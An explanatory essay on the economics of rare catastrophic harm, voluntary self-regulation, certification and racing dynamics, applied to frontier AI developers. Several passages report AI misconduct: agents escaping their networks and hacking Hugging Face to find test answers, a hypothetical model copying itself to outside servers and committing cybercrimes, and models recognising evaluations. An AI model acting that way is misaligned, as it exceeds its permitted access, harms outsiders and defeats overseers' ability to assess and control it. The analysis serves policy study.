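# Voluntary safety, independent certification and regulatory capture when the harm is rare and catastrophic

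## What makes a rare catastrophe different from ordinary harm to others?

Some companies' activities harm no outsiders in nearly every year but could, very occasionally, harm an enormous number of people. Nuclear power stations, large dams and chemical works are the long-standing examples. Lawmakers and researchers now add frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree about how to deal with such firms. Some expect the firms to make themselves safe, since a catastrophe would ruin them too. Others want an outside body to check and vouch for them, or a government to do the checking itself. Either kind of checking raises the worry that the firms will end up choosing, paying or influencing whoever checks them.

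An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and are not compensated. A factory's customers, for example, pay for its coal and wages but not for the damage its smoke does to the neighbours' lungs, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if it had to pay for that damage. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in economies.

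The usual remedies work fairly well for factory smoke. The neighbours can sue. A government can cap the smoke or tax it at roughly the value of the damage. Customers and investors who dislike the publicity can take their money elsewhere. All of these remedies depend on somebody seeing the harm, estimating the damage in money and making the factory bear that cost.

A tail risk is a harm of very low probability and very large size. To compare one with the steady damage from a factory, economists multiply the two numbers together:

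expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion runs an activity that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm to other people. Its expected harm is $1 trillion ÷ 1,000, or $1 billion a year. The firm will never do exactly $1 billion of damage in any year, but a thousand such firms with independent risks would cause one catastrophe a year on average, which is $1 billion of harm per firm.

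By this measure, the firm is no worse than a factory that does $1 billion of damage every year. If anything, the measure understates the harm, because a society can absorb a $1 billion loss every year far more easily than a $1 trillion loss all at once, and no payment can make up for a death. Still, $1 billion a year is a reasonable first estimate of what the firm should be willing to spend to remove the risk entirely, if it cared about strangers' losses as much as its own. The firm differs from the factory in whether anyone can make it take those losses into account.

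### Four features that weaken the usual remedies

A firm learns almost nothing from experience about its risk of a rare catastrophe. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 each year, the firm has a 97% chance of going thirty years without one. A firm ten times as dangerous, with a risk of 1 in 100 each year, still has a 74% chance. An observer who initially thought a firm equally likely to be either kind, and then saw it go thirty years without a catastrophe, should be only about 57% confident that it is the safer kind. A manager who stays for a decade will almost certainly leave believing that the precautions were adequate, whether or not they were.

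Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a related point about psychology. Where disasters are both severe and frequent, overconfident firms do not stay overconfident for long, because events correct them or competitors outlast them. Rare disasters leave the optimists in business. (Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has an interest in the case for insurance, though the company did not fund the article.)

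Smaller failures can supply some of the missing feedback. According to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped their networks and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, while looking for the answers to a test. Such an incident is informative, but it is much less clear how much it reveals about the yearly chance of something a thousand times worse, because nobody has a record of catastrophes to compare the near misses with.

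A firm may also be unable to pay for all the harm a catastrophe causes, in which case lawyers call it judgment-proof. If the catastrophe happens, a firm worth $100 billion would owe its victims $1 trillion, so they would recover at most a tenth of their losses even if a court gave them the whole company. The damages the firm could never pay do nothing to deter it. Insurance may not cover the unpaid damages either. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and that all American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so this accident would use up nearly all of that surplus.

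Real AI developers can be worth much more than the hypothetical firm. Trout's figures put Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about $60 billion in early 2025. By September 2026 its last private funding round had valued it at $965 billion and it was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion on the stock market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). But Anthropic could not simply draw on that valuation to compensate victims. It had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $8 billion, so nearly all of its value depends on investors expecting future profits, and they would stop expecting them just when victims sought compensation. Anthropic also warns in its public filing, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that no single insurer, and perhaps not even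 the whole industry, may have the capacity to insure against a catastrophic AI incident.

Most victims of a rare catastrophe are not the firm's customers. Trout classifies accidents by this distinction as well as by size. A plane crash caused by a manufacturing defect kills passengers, who bought tickets, while a reactor meltdown harms whoever lives downwind. By refusing to buy or by paying less, customers can punish a dangerous seller before anyone is hurt, although they often can't tell how safe a product is. People downwind of a reactor have no purchase to withhold. Trout's AI example is more extreme because the model has no customers yet. While still in testing, it copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

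The last difficulty is that nobody can measure the probability well. The 1 in 1,000 in the hypothetical is assumed. In practice an engineer might say 1 in 10,000 and a critic 1 in 100. The expected harm would be $100 million a year on the engineer's estimate and $10 billion on the critic's, and the right level of a tax, an insurance premium or a safety budget would change with it. This problem is separate from the lack of feedback, because in principle one can estimate the probability of a rare failure before it happens, by testing the parts and working out how they might fail together. For AI models, the tests themselves are in doubt. In its prospectus, as quoted by the Hindustan Times, Anthropic concedes that its models may notice when they are being evaluated, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test,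 the result gives little information about how it behaves elsewhere.

None of the four is unique to AI, and an industry can have one without the others. Airlines have catastrophic accidents, but the victims are largely customers and the industry has decades of crash data. The hard cases have all four, because a remedy that avoids one tends to be blocked by another. For instance, making a firm fully liable does little if the firm cannot pay, and compulsory insurance needs an insurer who can price the risk.

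### What the law counts as a catastrophe

American legislators have written a version of tail risk into statute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) records. It covers models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to either of these outcomes, from a single incident:

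- more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt; or
- property damage or losses above $1 billion.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Illinois and New York use nearly identical definitions in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

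The legislature thought voluntary effort fell short. In its findings, it cited concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks through both misuse and malfunction. It acknowledged that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but added that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient to protect the public.

The definition's thresholds are low compared with the hypothetical firm's catastrophe. The $1 billion minimum is a thousandth of $1 trillion, and a company worth $100 billion could pay for an accident of that size many times over. The statutory category therefore includes some accidents that ordinary lawsuits might deter quite well and others that they could not. The definition also gives no figure for probability, so "foreseeable and material" could describe a 1 in 20 chance or a 1 in 2,000 chance.

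The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that went to committee in July 2026, uses the same thresholds and adds a test of how much safety is enough. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the anticipated benefits of the model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. That is close to comparing expected benefit with expected harm. On this reading, the hypothetical firm would pass if its product brought society more than $1 billion of benefit a year. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 100, the required benefit would be $10 billion, so the result could depend on that probability, the hardest number to measure. The test also permits an externality, because the people who benefit need not be the people who bear the risk.

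Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that focusing on catastrophe favours an agenda set by developers over known and more common harms, most of which fall far below these thresholds. The single-incident rule partly supports them, since a fault that did $10 million of damage on each of a thousand separate occasions would not meet the $1 billion test. This is a good reason not to treat a catastrophe law as a complete AI law. But it does not make rare and very large harms any easier to control, and a company that handles everyday complaints carefully has not shown that it is careful about catastrophic risks.

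### Who might control the risk

The available arrangements run, roughly, from those in which the firm answers only to itself to those in which an outsider can stop it.

| Arrangement | How it works | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-mitigation | The firm lowers the risk it creates for others without any legal compulsion. | A homeowner fences a swimming pool where no rule requires a fence. |
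| Industry body | Firms in one trade set shared rules and police each other, usually through a joint organisation. | American advertising associations support a body that reviews misleading advertisements. |
| Certifier the firm pays | The firm chooses and pays an outsider to check it against a standard and report the result. | A company hires an accounting firm to audit its books. |
| Licensed certifier | A government decides which private checkers may do the work, and can withdraw its permission. | In Britain, authorised private garages carry out the annual roadworthiness test on cars. |
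| Insurer with money at stake | A company that must pay for some of the damage sets a price and conditions for its cover. | A car insurer charges more to a driver with a record of crashes. |
| Government reviewer | Public officials examine the activity themselves and can forbid it. | A health inspector closes a dirty restaurant kitchen. |

The order is only approximate. A licence determines who may do the check, but the British car owner still chooses the garage and pays the fee. An insurer can be stricter than a government inspector if a firm cannot operate without cover, but it has no power over a firm that can. Insurers also sometimes act well beyond their own contracts. Trout describes how American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crashworthiness ratings.

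Frontier AI already has examples from the middle of the range. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would have the Department of Commerce license certifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluation currently happens mostly when a developer invites it or pays for it, and that the developer largely controls the terms in both cases.

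More outside control is not always better, because an outsider knows less about the activity than the firm does, and an industry has a reason to try to steer any body with power over it. Regulatory capture is the consistent or repeated steering of rules or regulators toward the industry's interest and away from the public's. It is a danger for both the private certifier in the middle of the table and the government reviewer at the bottom. Much of this outside control would be unnecessary if the firm at the top would deal with the risk voluntarily.

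## Why would a firm reduce a risk that others bear?

A firm may spend money on protecting strangers even when no law requires it. Its owners may fear losing the business, or its managers may care about the people at risk. Customers, staff and investors may press for safety. The firm may also need the public's goodwill or hope to prevent a stricter law. These motives can lead companies to cut pollution and sell safer products. They are less effective against rare catastrophes, because most of them depend on someone outside the firm noticing how large the risk is.

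### Survival and conviction

A firm has a reason to protect itself from a catastrophe even if no outsider can observe how safe it is. The hypothetical firm worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A catastrophe would bankrupt it, so its owners face an expected loss of $100 billion ÷ 1,000, or $100 million a year. Owners who cared only about money and understood the risk would pay up to that amount to remove it. That would fund a large safety department, but it is only a tenth of the $1 billion a year that removing the risk is worth to everyone, because the firm is judgment-proof for harm beyond its own value.

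Fear of ruin can also make firms watch one another. If the public would respond to one accident by closing a whole industry, every firm has a stake in its competitors' safety. This is partly why American nuclear operators set up a joint safety body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Leaders who care about strangers would go further. Their concern can be written as a weight, w, running from 0 (indifference) to 1 (a stranger's dollar matters as much as the firm's own):

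most the firm would spend = probability × (the firm's loss + w × the victims' uncompensated loss)

If the firm pays out its whole $100 billion in damages, the victims still lose $900 billion. Indifferent leaders would therefore spend up to $100 million a year, leaders with a w of 0.1 up to $190 million, and fully impartial leaders the whole $1 billion. Leaders acting from conviction would spend money to protect strangers even if no customer or official knew that the risk existed.

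But leaders' impartial concern for others is only as good as their estimate of the risk. Impartial leaders who believe the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 would spend no more than $10 million a year and, as Trout observed, optimists tend to stay in business when disasters are rare. Leaders can also lose their jobs to less scrupulous successors. And a leader who expects a careless rival to win the race if their own firm stops may conclude that continuing is the responsible choice.

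### Customers, and the firms that build on an AI model

Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, divide economists' explanations of voluntary environmental effort into market motives and political ones. The market motives are to win customers who will pay more for a green product, to motivate staff, and to attract investors. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford, doubts that customers will pay more, citing evidence that shoppers are sensitive to price and care little about corporate responsibility.

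Businesses that buy AI may be more demanding, since a bad model can get them into trouble. Tomei, Jain and Franklin argue in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) that uncertainty about risk is already a major barrier to companies adopting AI, and that insurance, audits and purchasing standards could reward developers for reducing it. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

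Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how this reward could reach an AI developer. His example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots all run on the same model. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the loss of reputation or pays the penalty. The developer, or provider, bears none of that cost directly. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for sales. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

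cost = a + b ÷ N^β

N is the effective amount of safety training data from the provider and the agency combined. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, the extra cost of accidents at the model's baseline safety is b, and β determines how quickly more data reduces accidents.

So both sides pay for safety. Accidents cost the agencies money, and because a safer model saves them money, the provider can charge them higher fees for it. But the provider recovers only part of the saving this way, so it may invest too little. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't end up doing so when each negotiates its fee separately.

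Competition among the agencies, by contrast, gives each one a reason to invest more in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, his formulas put each agency's target for N about 53% above the level that would be best for industry profit. But more competition also shrinks profits, and Tsoy finds that this can lower total investment in safety.

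Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, and his result would probably not hold if it were included. A travel agency loses money when its chatbot misstates a refund policy, but in an ordinary year it loses none from using a model that could help a stranger build a biological weapon. For that danger b is close to zero, so the amount of safety the agencies want falls to zero. They would not pay a higher fee for the protection, so the provider would earn nothing extra by supplying it. Some training against everyday misuse may reduce the larger danger too, but only as a by-product. Tsoy's main model also has a single provider, so his finding about competition applies to travel agencies, not to rival AI developers.

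### Staff and investors

Employees are better placed than customers to press for protection against a catastrophe, because some of them know the activity first-hand and can threaten to leave. They may also own shares. Their warnings influence the firm only if it would struggle to replace them.

Investors have power over the firm but a narrower interest. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment by this formula:

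risk-adjusted value = expected return − (aversion to risk × variability of returns)

The expected return counts only the investor's own gains and losses, so it leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it. For the hypothetical firm, the chance of a catastrophe lowers the expected return by $100 million a year and makes returns somewhat more variable. Both effects would be the same if the catastrophe did $10 trillion of harm instead of $1 trillion, because shareholders can lose no more than their $100 billion.

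Investors react to harm that they can see and that might cost them money. In 1989 the US government first published the Toxics Release Inventory, a register of the chemicals that individual factories emit. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) cites research showing that the stock value of the reporting firms fell by $4.1 million the day it was published, and that the firms with the largest falls later cut emissions more than their industry peers. But the register gave investors a quantity for each factory, and no comparable register exists for the probability of a catastrophe.

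### Legitimacy

People who never buy a firm's products can still object to its existence. In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of its society. In the review *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016), Deephouse, Bundy, Suchman and colleagues drop "desirable" to avoid confusion with reputation. They distinguish pragmatic grounds for accepting an organisation (it benefits the person judging) from moral ones (it benefits society). Customers could accept a firm that endangers strangers because it benefits them, while everyone else objects on moral grounds.

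Losing legitimacy can be expensive, because many people refuse to deal with an organisation they consider illegitimate and governments can shut it out of a market. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of British Columbia, which decided to grant access to its timber only to contractors who could show that they and their subcontractors met safety standards. Of all the outside pressures on a firm, the threat of losing legitimacy is the most likely to make it reduce harm to strangers, because people who live downwind of a plant can vote even if they don't buy its products.

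The fear of losing public trust is weaker before an accident than after one. Most people take most organisations for granted most of the time, and they have little reason to stop after thirty years without an accident. Even after an accident, the company often survives. Deephouse and colleagues observe that scandal destroyed Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, but that it more often leaves lingering concern, as with BP, Exxon and Union Carbide. A company that expects to survive a period of distrust has less to fear than one that expects to close.

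### Acting before the law does

Governments can turn public unease into a legal requirement, which gives firms a reason to act early. Maxwell and colleagues model this as a game in three stages:

1. Firms choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily. The cuts are visible and binding.
2. Citizens decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter rule. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the two efforts together determine the rule.
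3. The firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rule results.

The firms voluntarily do just enough to keep households from campaigning for a strict law. Suppose the law would be worth $100 a year to each household, but campaigning for it would cost each household $30. Each household would gain $70 by campaigning, so the firms can prevent the campaign by giving each one something worth about $70. If campaigning costs $90, about $10 is enough. If it costs more than $100, households would not campaign anyway, so the firms offer nothing. The firms may also offer nothing when campaigning is very cheap, because satisfying the households would cost more than fighting them.

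Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, consider a regulator who negotiates with a firm while legislation remains possible. If a law would cost the firm $800 million a year and has a 50% chance of passing, the firm should accept any voluntary deal that costs it less than $400 million a year. At a 10% chance, the limit is $80 million. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they find that agreements are generally stronger when legislation is more likely. If the probability is high enough, the agreement may, but need not, reach the level that is best for society.

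When an industry has many firms, each would like the others to pay to prevent a law. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms acting separately can still forestall a law, but in fewer circumstances than firms that coordinate. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) finds that some firms may act for the whole industry while the rest free ride.

Data on American chemical releases fit the theory. Maxwell and colleagues followed 17 toxic chemicals whose release the government did not regulate at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states with more conservation group members per head released less per dollar of goods shipped. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because there are no figures from before the register began and so nobody can say how fast releases were already falling. The threat of law is also not the only possible motive.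 *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* notes that firms have joined voluntary agreements without any strong threat.

When a catastrophe is rare, the threat of law may be weak until one happens. Frontier AI is a partial exception, since California, Illinois and New York passed laws before any catastrophe on the scale of the $1 trillion example.

### When does voluntary action buy off a better law?

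Maxwell and colleagues conclude that when firms forestall a law by making voluntary cuts, both they and the public are usually better off than if the two sides had fought over whether to pass it. The firms would not volunteer unless it was profitable. The public could still lobby for a law, and would start from a better position because the cuts are already in place, so if it chooses not to, it must prefer the voluntary cuts alone. The proof requires that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works. The economists also compare the voluntary cuts with the law that citizens would actually have won, which they expect to be too weak because citizens are numerous and tend to leave the campaigning to each other.

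Fleckinger and Glachant are less optimistic. In their model, a regulator must work to get a law passed, and works less hard if the firm has already made some effort, because the law would then add less. If legislation is the regulator's only tool, the firm's early effort still helps, because those measures remain in place if the law fails. But if the regulator would accept a negotiated agreement instead, a small early effort weakens the threat of legislation and so reduces the regulator's bargaining power. The firm then gets a less demanding agreement, and society is worse off than if the firm had made no early effort.

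Both models assume that people can judge what the firm has done. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how people respond in practice by asking voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, before and after describing a voluntary programme. The programmes were either demanding (70% recycled content) or modest (30%), and either all companies or only half took part. When companies did nothing, the side favouring regulation dominated in 68% of the team's simulations. That share fell to 4% when every company joined a demanding programme and to 16% when every company joined a modest one. Companies could therefore get most of the political benefit with less than half the recycled content.

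These were survey answers about packaging, and real legislatures may behave differently. Still, the respondents knew the exact recycled content and gave more weight to how many companies had joined. With a tail risk they would not have an exact figure to ignore. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, raise the same concern about AI, warning that self-regulation can reduce support for binding rules while creating only an appearance of accountability. (Freedman runs Fathom, and the article promotes licensed private verifiers as the remedy.)

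Egorov and Harstad (2017) find that self-regulation saves administrative expense but delays public regulation. If a firm's true risk of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year, the chance of one during a five-year delay is almost 5%, minus any reduction from the voluntary measures.

Voluntary action can also hurt the firm. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) show in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that if a law passes anyway, regulators may demand more from a firm that has already shown it can do better. A firm that has found a cheap way to reduce its risk may therefore prefer not to reveal it.

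### Visible effort and costly signals

A firm that wants goodwill, or wants to avoid a law, needs outsiders to believe that it is safe, which is different from being safe. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. The structures can then become detached from the daily work. People rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspecting what happens.

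Suppose two firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every year. One spends $5 million a year on a safety committee and a long published policy, but its engineers work as before. The other spends $100 million a year changing how it works and halves its risk. After ten years, the first firm has a 99% chance of a clean record and the second a 99.5% chance. An outsider who sees two clean records and two published policies has almost no reason to trust the second firm more, and the first has more money left for publicity. The committee is not evidence of bad faith, since its members may believe in their work and a careful firm would probably have one too.

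The careful firm will be believed only if it does something that a careless one would find too expensive to copy. Suppose it deposits $1 billion with an outside body and forfeits the money if inspectors find a serious breach of its safety rules. If a careful firm has a 5% chance of such a breach each year and a careless one has a 50% chance, the deposit costs the careful firm an expected $50 million a year and the careless one $500 million. If being trusted is worth $200 million a year, only the careful firm will make the deposit. A promise to pay $1 billion after a catastrophe would not distinguish the two, because either firm would already be bankrupt.

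Maxwell and colleagues mention some commitments that a firm cannot easily reverse. It can build pollution controls into its production technology, or sell an environmental group the legal right to dictate its methods, which could stop a logging company from clear-cutting a forest. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer might be a contract that lets an outside body block a model's release, and that the developer cannot cancel when a release looks lucrative. A safety policy that the developer can rewrite at will is a much weaker signal, because a careless developer could publish the same one.

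High cost is not enough, since a firm could spend heavily on precautions that do nothing. The deposit works only if the breaches that inspectors look for actually make a catastrophe more likely and the inspectors are willing to report them.

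## Why would the same firm do too little?

Managers who understand a risk perfectly, and who want their company to survive, can still turn down a precaution that would be a bargain for everyone else. Suppose the hypothetical firm could halve its yearly chance of catastrophe, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, by spending $200 million a year. The precaution removes a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster:

value to society = 1/2,000 × $1 trillion = $500 million a year

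value to the firm = 1/2,000 × $100 billion = $50 million a year

The firm would pay $200 million for the precaution and gain $50 million, so it refuses. Society loses a net benefit of $300 million a year.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the general case. Spending x on care reduces the probability of an accident to p(x). The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × harm. An injurer who can't pay for all the harm, and who cares only about the average financial result, minimises x + p(x) × assets instead. Since the assets are smaller than the harm, the injurer spends too little on care. Shavell proves that under strict liability, where injurers must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, care rises with assets. An injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

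The same limit encourages firms to start activities they should leave alone. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The hypothetical firm's owners have an expected loss from a catastrophe of only $100 million a year, so they would go ahead with any activity that earned them more than that, even though the expected harm is $1 billion.

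Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only after failing to take proper care. This gives a stronger incentive than strict liability, because proper care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. Suppose the precaution cost $80 million a year and counted as proper care, and the firm stood to lose only damages. Under strict liability, the firm would still refuse the precaution, because it would reduce expected damages by only $50 million. Under negligence, the firm would accept it to avoid the whole $100 million expected loss. If the precaution cost $200 million, the firm would refuse it under either rule.

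A negligence rule also requires a court to find out how careful the firm was, and some kinds of care are hard to observe. An outsider can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its reactor operators. Compulsory insurance has the same problem. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe what the firm does and to weaken it when they cannot.

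Trout reports strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms unable to pay for their damage take less care. In theory, though, the risk of bankruptcy makes care slightly cheaper, because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on care anyway. This discount is trivial for a rare catastrophe, since a 1 in 2,000 chance of bankruptcy takes only about $100,000 off the $200 million.

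### When one firm's disaster ruins its rivals

Now suppose there are five such firms, and a disaster at any of them would ruin all five because the public would insist on closing the industry. One firm's precaution then protects $500 billion of company value, so it is worth $250 million a year to the industry but only $50 million to the firm that pays for it. No firm would buy the precaution alone, but a joint body with power over all five would require it.

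All five would benefit from such a requirement. Each would spend $200 million and avoid five separate 1 in 2,000 chances of ruin, which together are worth $250 million. But each would do better still if the other four paid and it didn't:

| Yearly gain to one firm | The other four take the precaution | The other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the precaution | $50 million | −$150 million |
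| It does not | $200 million | $0 |

Firms in the industry share its reputation, so a careless firm can free ride on its rivals' care. A promise to take the precaution would not solve this, because a firm that secretly broke it would save $200 million a year and its accident record would almost certainly look the same as everyone else's. The joint body would have to inspect its members and be able to punish them.

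Even a joint body that did this perfectly would consider only the industry's losses. If the precaution cost $400 million a year, it would still be worth the money to society, but all five firms would vote against it.

Caring about strangers does not fully solve the problem either. Trout points to the "unilateralist's curse": when any of several well-meaning people can take a harmful step alone, the one who most underestimates the harm goes ahead. Suppose five conscientious AI developers each assess whether a dangerous kind of model is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it. They would do better if they shared what they knew before anyone acted.

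### Racing to be first

In a race, a careful firm loses time as well as money. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams competing for a large prize, supremacy in some field of AI. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. A team that skips them moves s times as fast, but has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

In a short race for a big prize, the cost of precautions and the income earned along the way hardly matter. The payoffs then depend only on s and r. Give a team 100 points per unit of time for winning alone at normal speed:

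- Two safe teams are equally likely to win, so they average 50 points each.
- A team that skips precautions against a safe rival wins sooner, if it avoids disaster, and averages 100 × s × (1 − r). The safe rival gets nothing.
- Two teams that both skip precautions average 50 × s × (1 − r) each.

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster, the payoffs are:

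| Points for one team | Rival is safe | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe | 50 | 0 |
| It skips precautions | 60 | 30 |

A team earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Both teams therefore skip them and earn 30 points each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had taken precautions.

This happens only within a certain range of risk. The teams are jointly better off being safe if 50 is more than 50 × s × (1 − r), which simplifies to:

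r > 1 − 1/s

To predict what the teams will actually do, Han and colleagues simulate a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe conduct is favoured if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 50 + 0 to be more than 100 × s × (1 − r) + 50 × s × (1 − r), or:

r > 1 − 1/(3s)

When s is 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Between them the teams skip precautions even though they would all be better off safe. Above 78% the danger is great enough to keep them careful. With five teams the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger field is more likely to contain a team that cuts corners. (The conditions appear the wrong way round in Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, which adds private regulators to the model. Writing p for the chance of avoiding disaster, it gives p > 1/(3s) as the condition for safe conduct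 to win out. The payoffs imply p < 1/(3s). As printed, teams would be careful only when disaster was unlikely.)

The length of the race matters too. If the race is so long that teams care more about their regular income than the final prize, safe teams take over at the same 60% risk. Frontier developers would behave more like the short-race teams if they believed a decisive lead was only a few years away.

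These risks are far larger than a tail risk. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, two teams that skip precautions earn almost 75 points each instead of 50, so both prefer to race and there is no dilemma. This is because a team loses only its own winnings in a disaster in the basic model. Han and colleagues also try a version in which a disaster destroys the rival's winnings, but the limits for a short race stay the same. Nobody outside the race loses anything in either version.

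The two teams' payoffs leave out the harm that a rare catastrophe would do to outsiders. Skipping precautions raises the teams' combined income by about 50 points. Suppose those points are worth $500 million a year, and that skipping precautions exposes outsiders to an expected harm of $1 billion a year. Society is then worse off, but the teams make the same choices because their own payoffs have not changed. A pact between them would not help, because neither wants one. By contrast, the five firms whose fates are linked would all gain from a binding agreement.

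Racing can be worthwhile despite the added harm. If speed were worth $50 billion a year to the teams, and that income came from real benefits to customers, the benefits could outweigh $1 billion of expected harm. The teams would race whether or not the benefits outweighed the harm, since nothing in their payoffs distinguishes the two cases.

### Copied research, rescues and optimism

Firms can copy one another's safety research. Suppose a research programme costing $200 million a year would let all five firms halve their risk, and that a disaster now ruins only the firm responsible. The research is worth $2.5 billion a year to society and $250 million to the five firms together, but only $50 million to the firm that pays for it. Copying improves safety once the research exists, but it also means each firm would rather wait for a rival to do the work.

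Owners who expect a government rescue expect to lose less in a disaster. If they think the state would save $40 billion of their $100 billion, the original precaution is worth $30 million a year to them instead of $50 million. Besides direct bailouts, Trout counts emergency services, relief paid to victims, and favourable loans or contracts that help an important industry recover.

Managers may care about a shorter period than owners do. Someone who runs the firm for four years has a 99.6% chance of leaving before any catastrophe. The precaution would raise that to 99.8% but cut profits by $200 million a year. Trout cites a large body of sociological research in which managers resist safety spending that conflicts with profits.

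When disasters are rare, a firm that underestimates the risk can stay in business, and it may even get ahead of its competitors because it spends less on precautions and moves faster. Trout compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the prize's value the most. People also tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to exaggerate them greatly.

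### Which of these affect AI developers?

Trout examined the frontier AI industry in 2025 for each of these problems:

| Problem | Trout's assessment |
|---|---|
| Too few assets to pay for the harm | Very unlikely at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for a liability of $20 billion, but plausible at many start-ups. Not the main problem. |
| Racing for market share | Strong. Developers neglect catastrophic risks, though not the faults that customers notice. |
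| Research that rivals can copy | Probably leaves exploratory safety research short of money. |
| Free riding on a shared reputation | Likely for rare disasters, judging by nuclear power. No major AI accident has yet tested it. |
| Expected rescue | Growing, as governments come to see the industry as vital. A public backlash would make a rescue less likely. |
| Short horizons | Likely, especially at start-ups that must raise revenue quickly. |
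| Overconfidence | Widespread in a young industry with many start-ups. |

Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main problem and was surprised to conclude otherwise. That conclusion depends heavily on Trout's estimate that one company can buy at most $20 billion of cover, which is only 2% of the hypothetical $1 trillion catastrophe. A company that could easily pay $20 billion might still be unable to pay most of $1 trillion, so judgment-proofness may matter much more for the largest disasters than Trout's ranking suggests.

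Trout also guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is plausible, but it is a guess about only two people.

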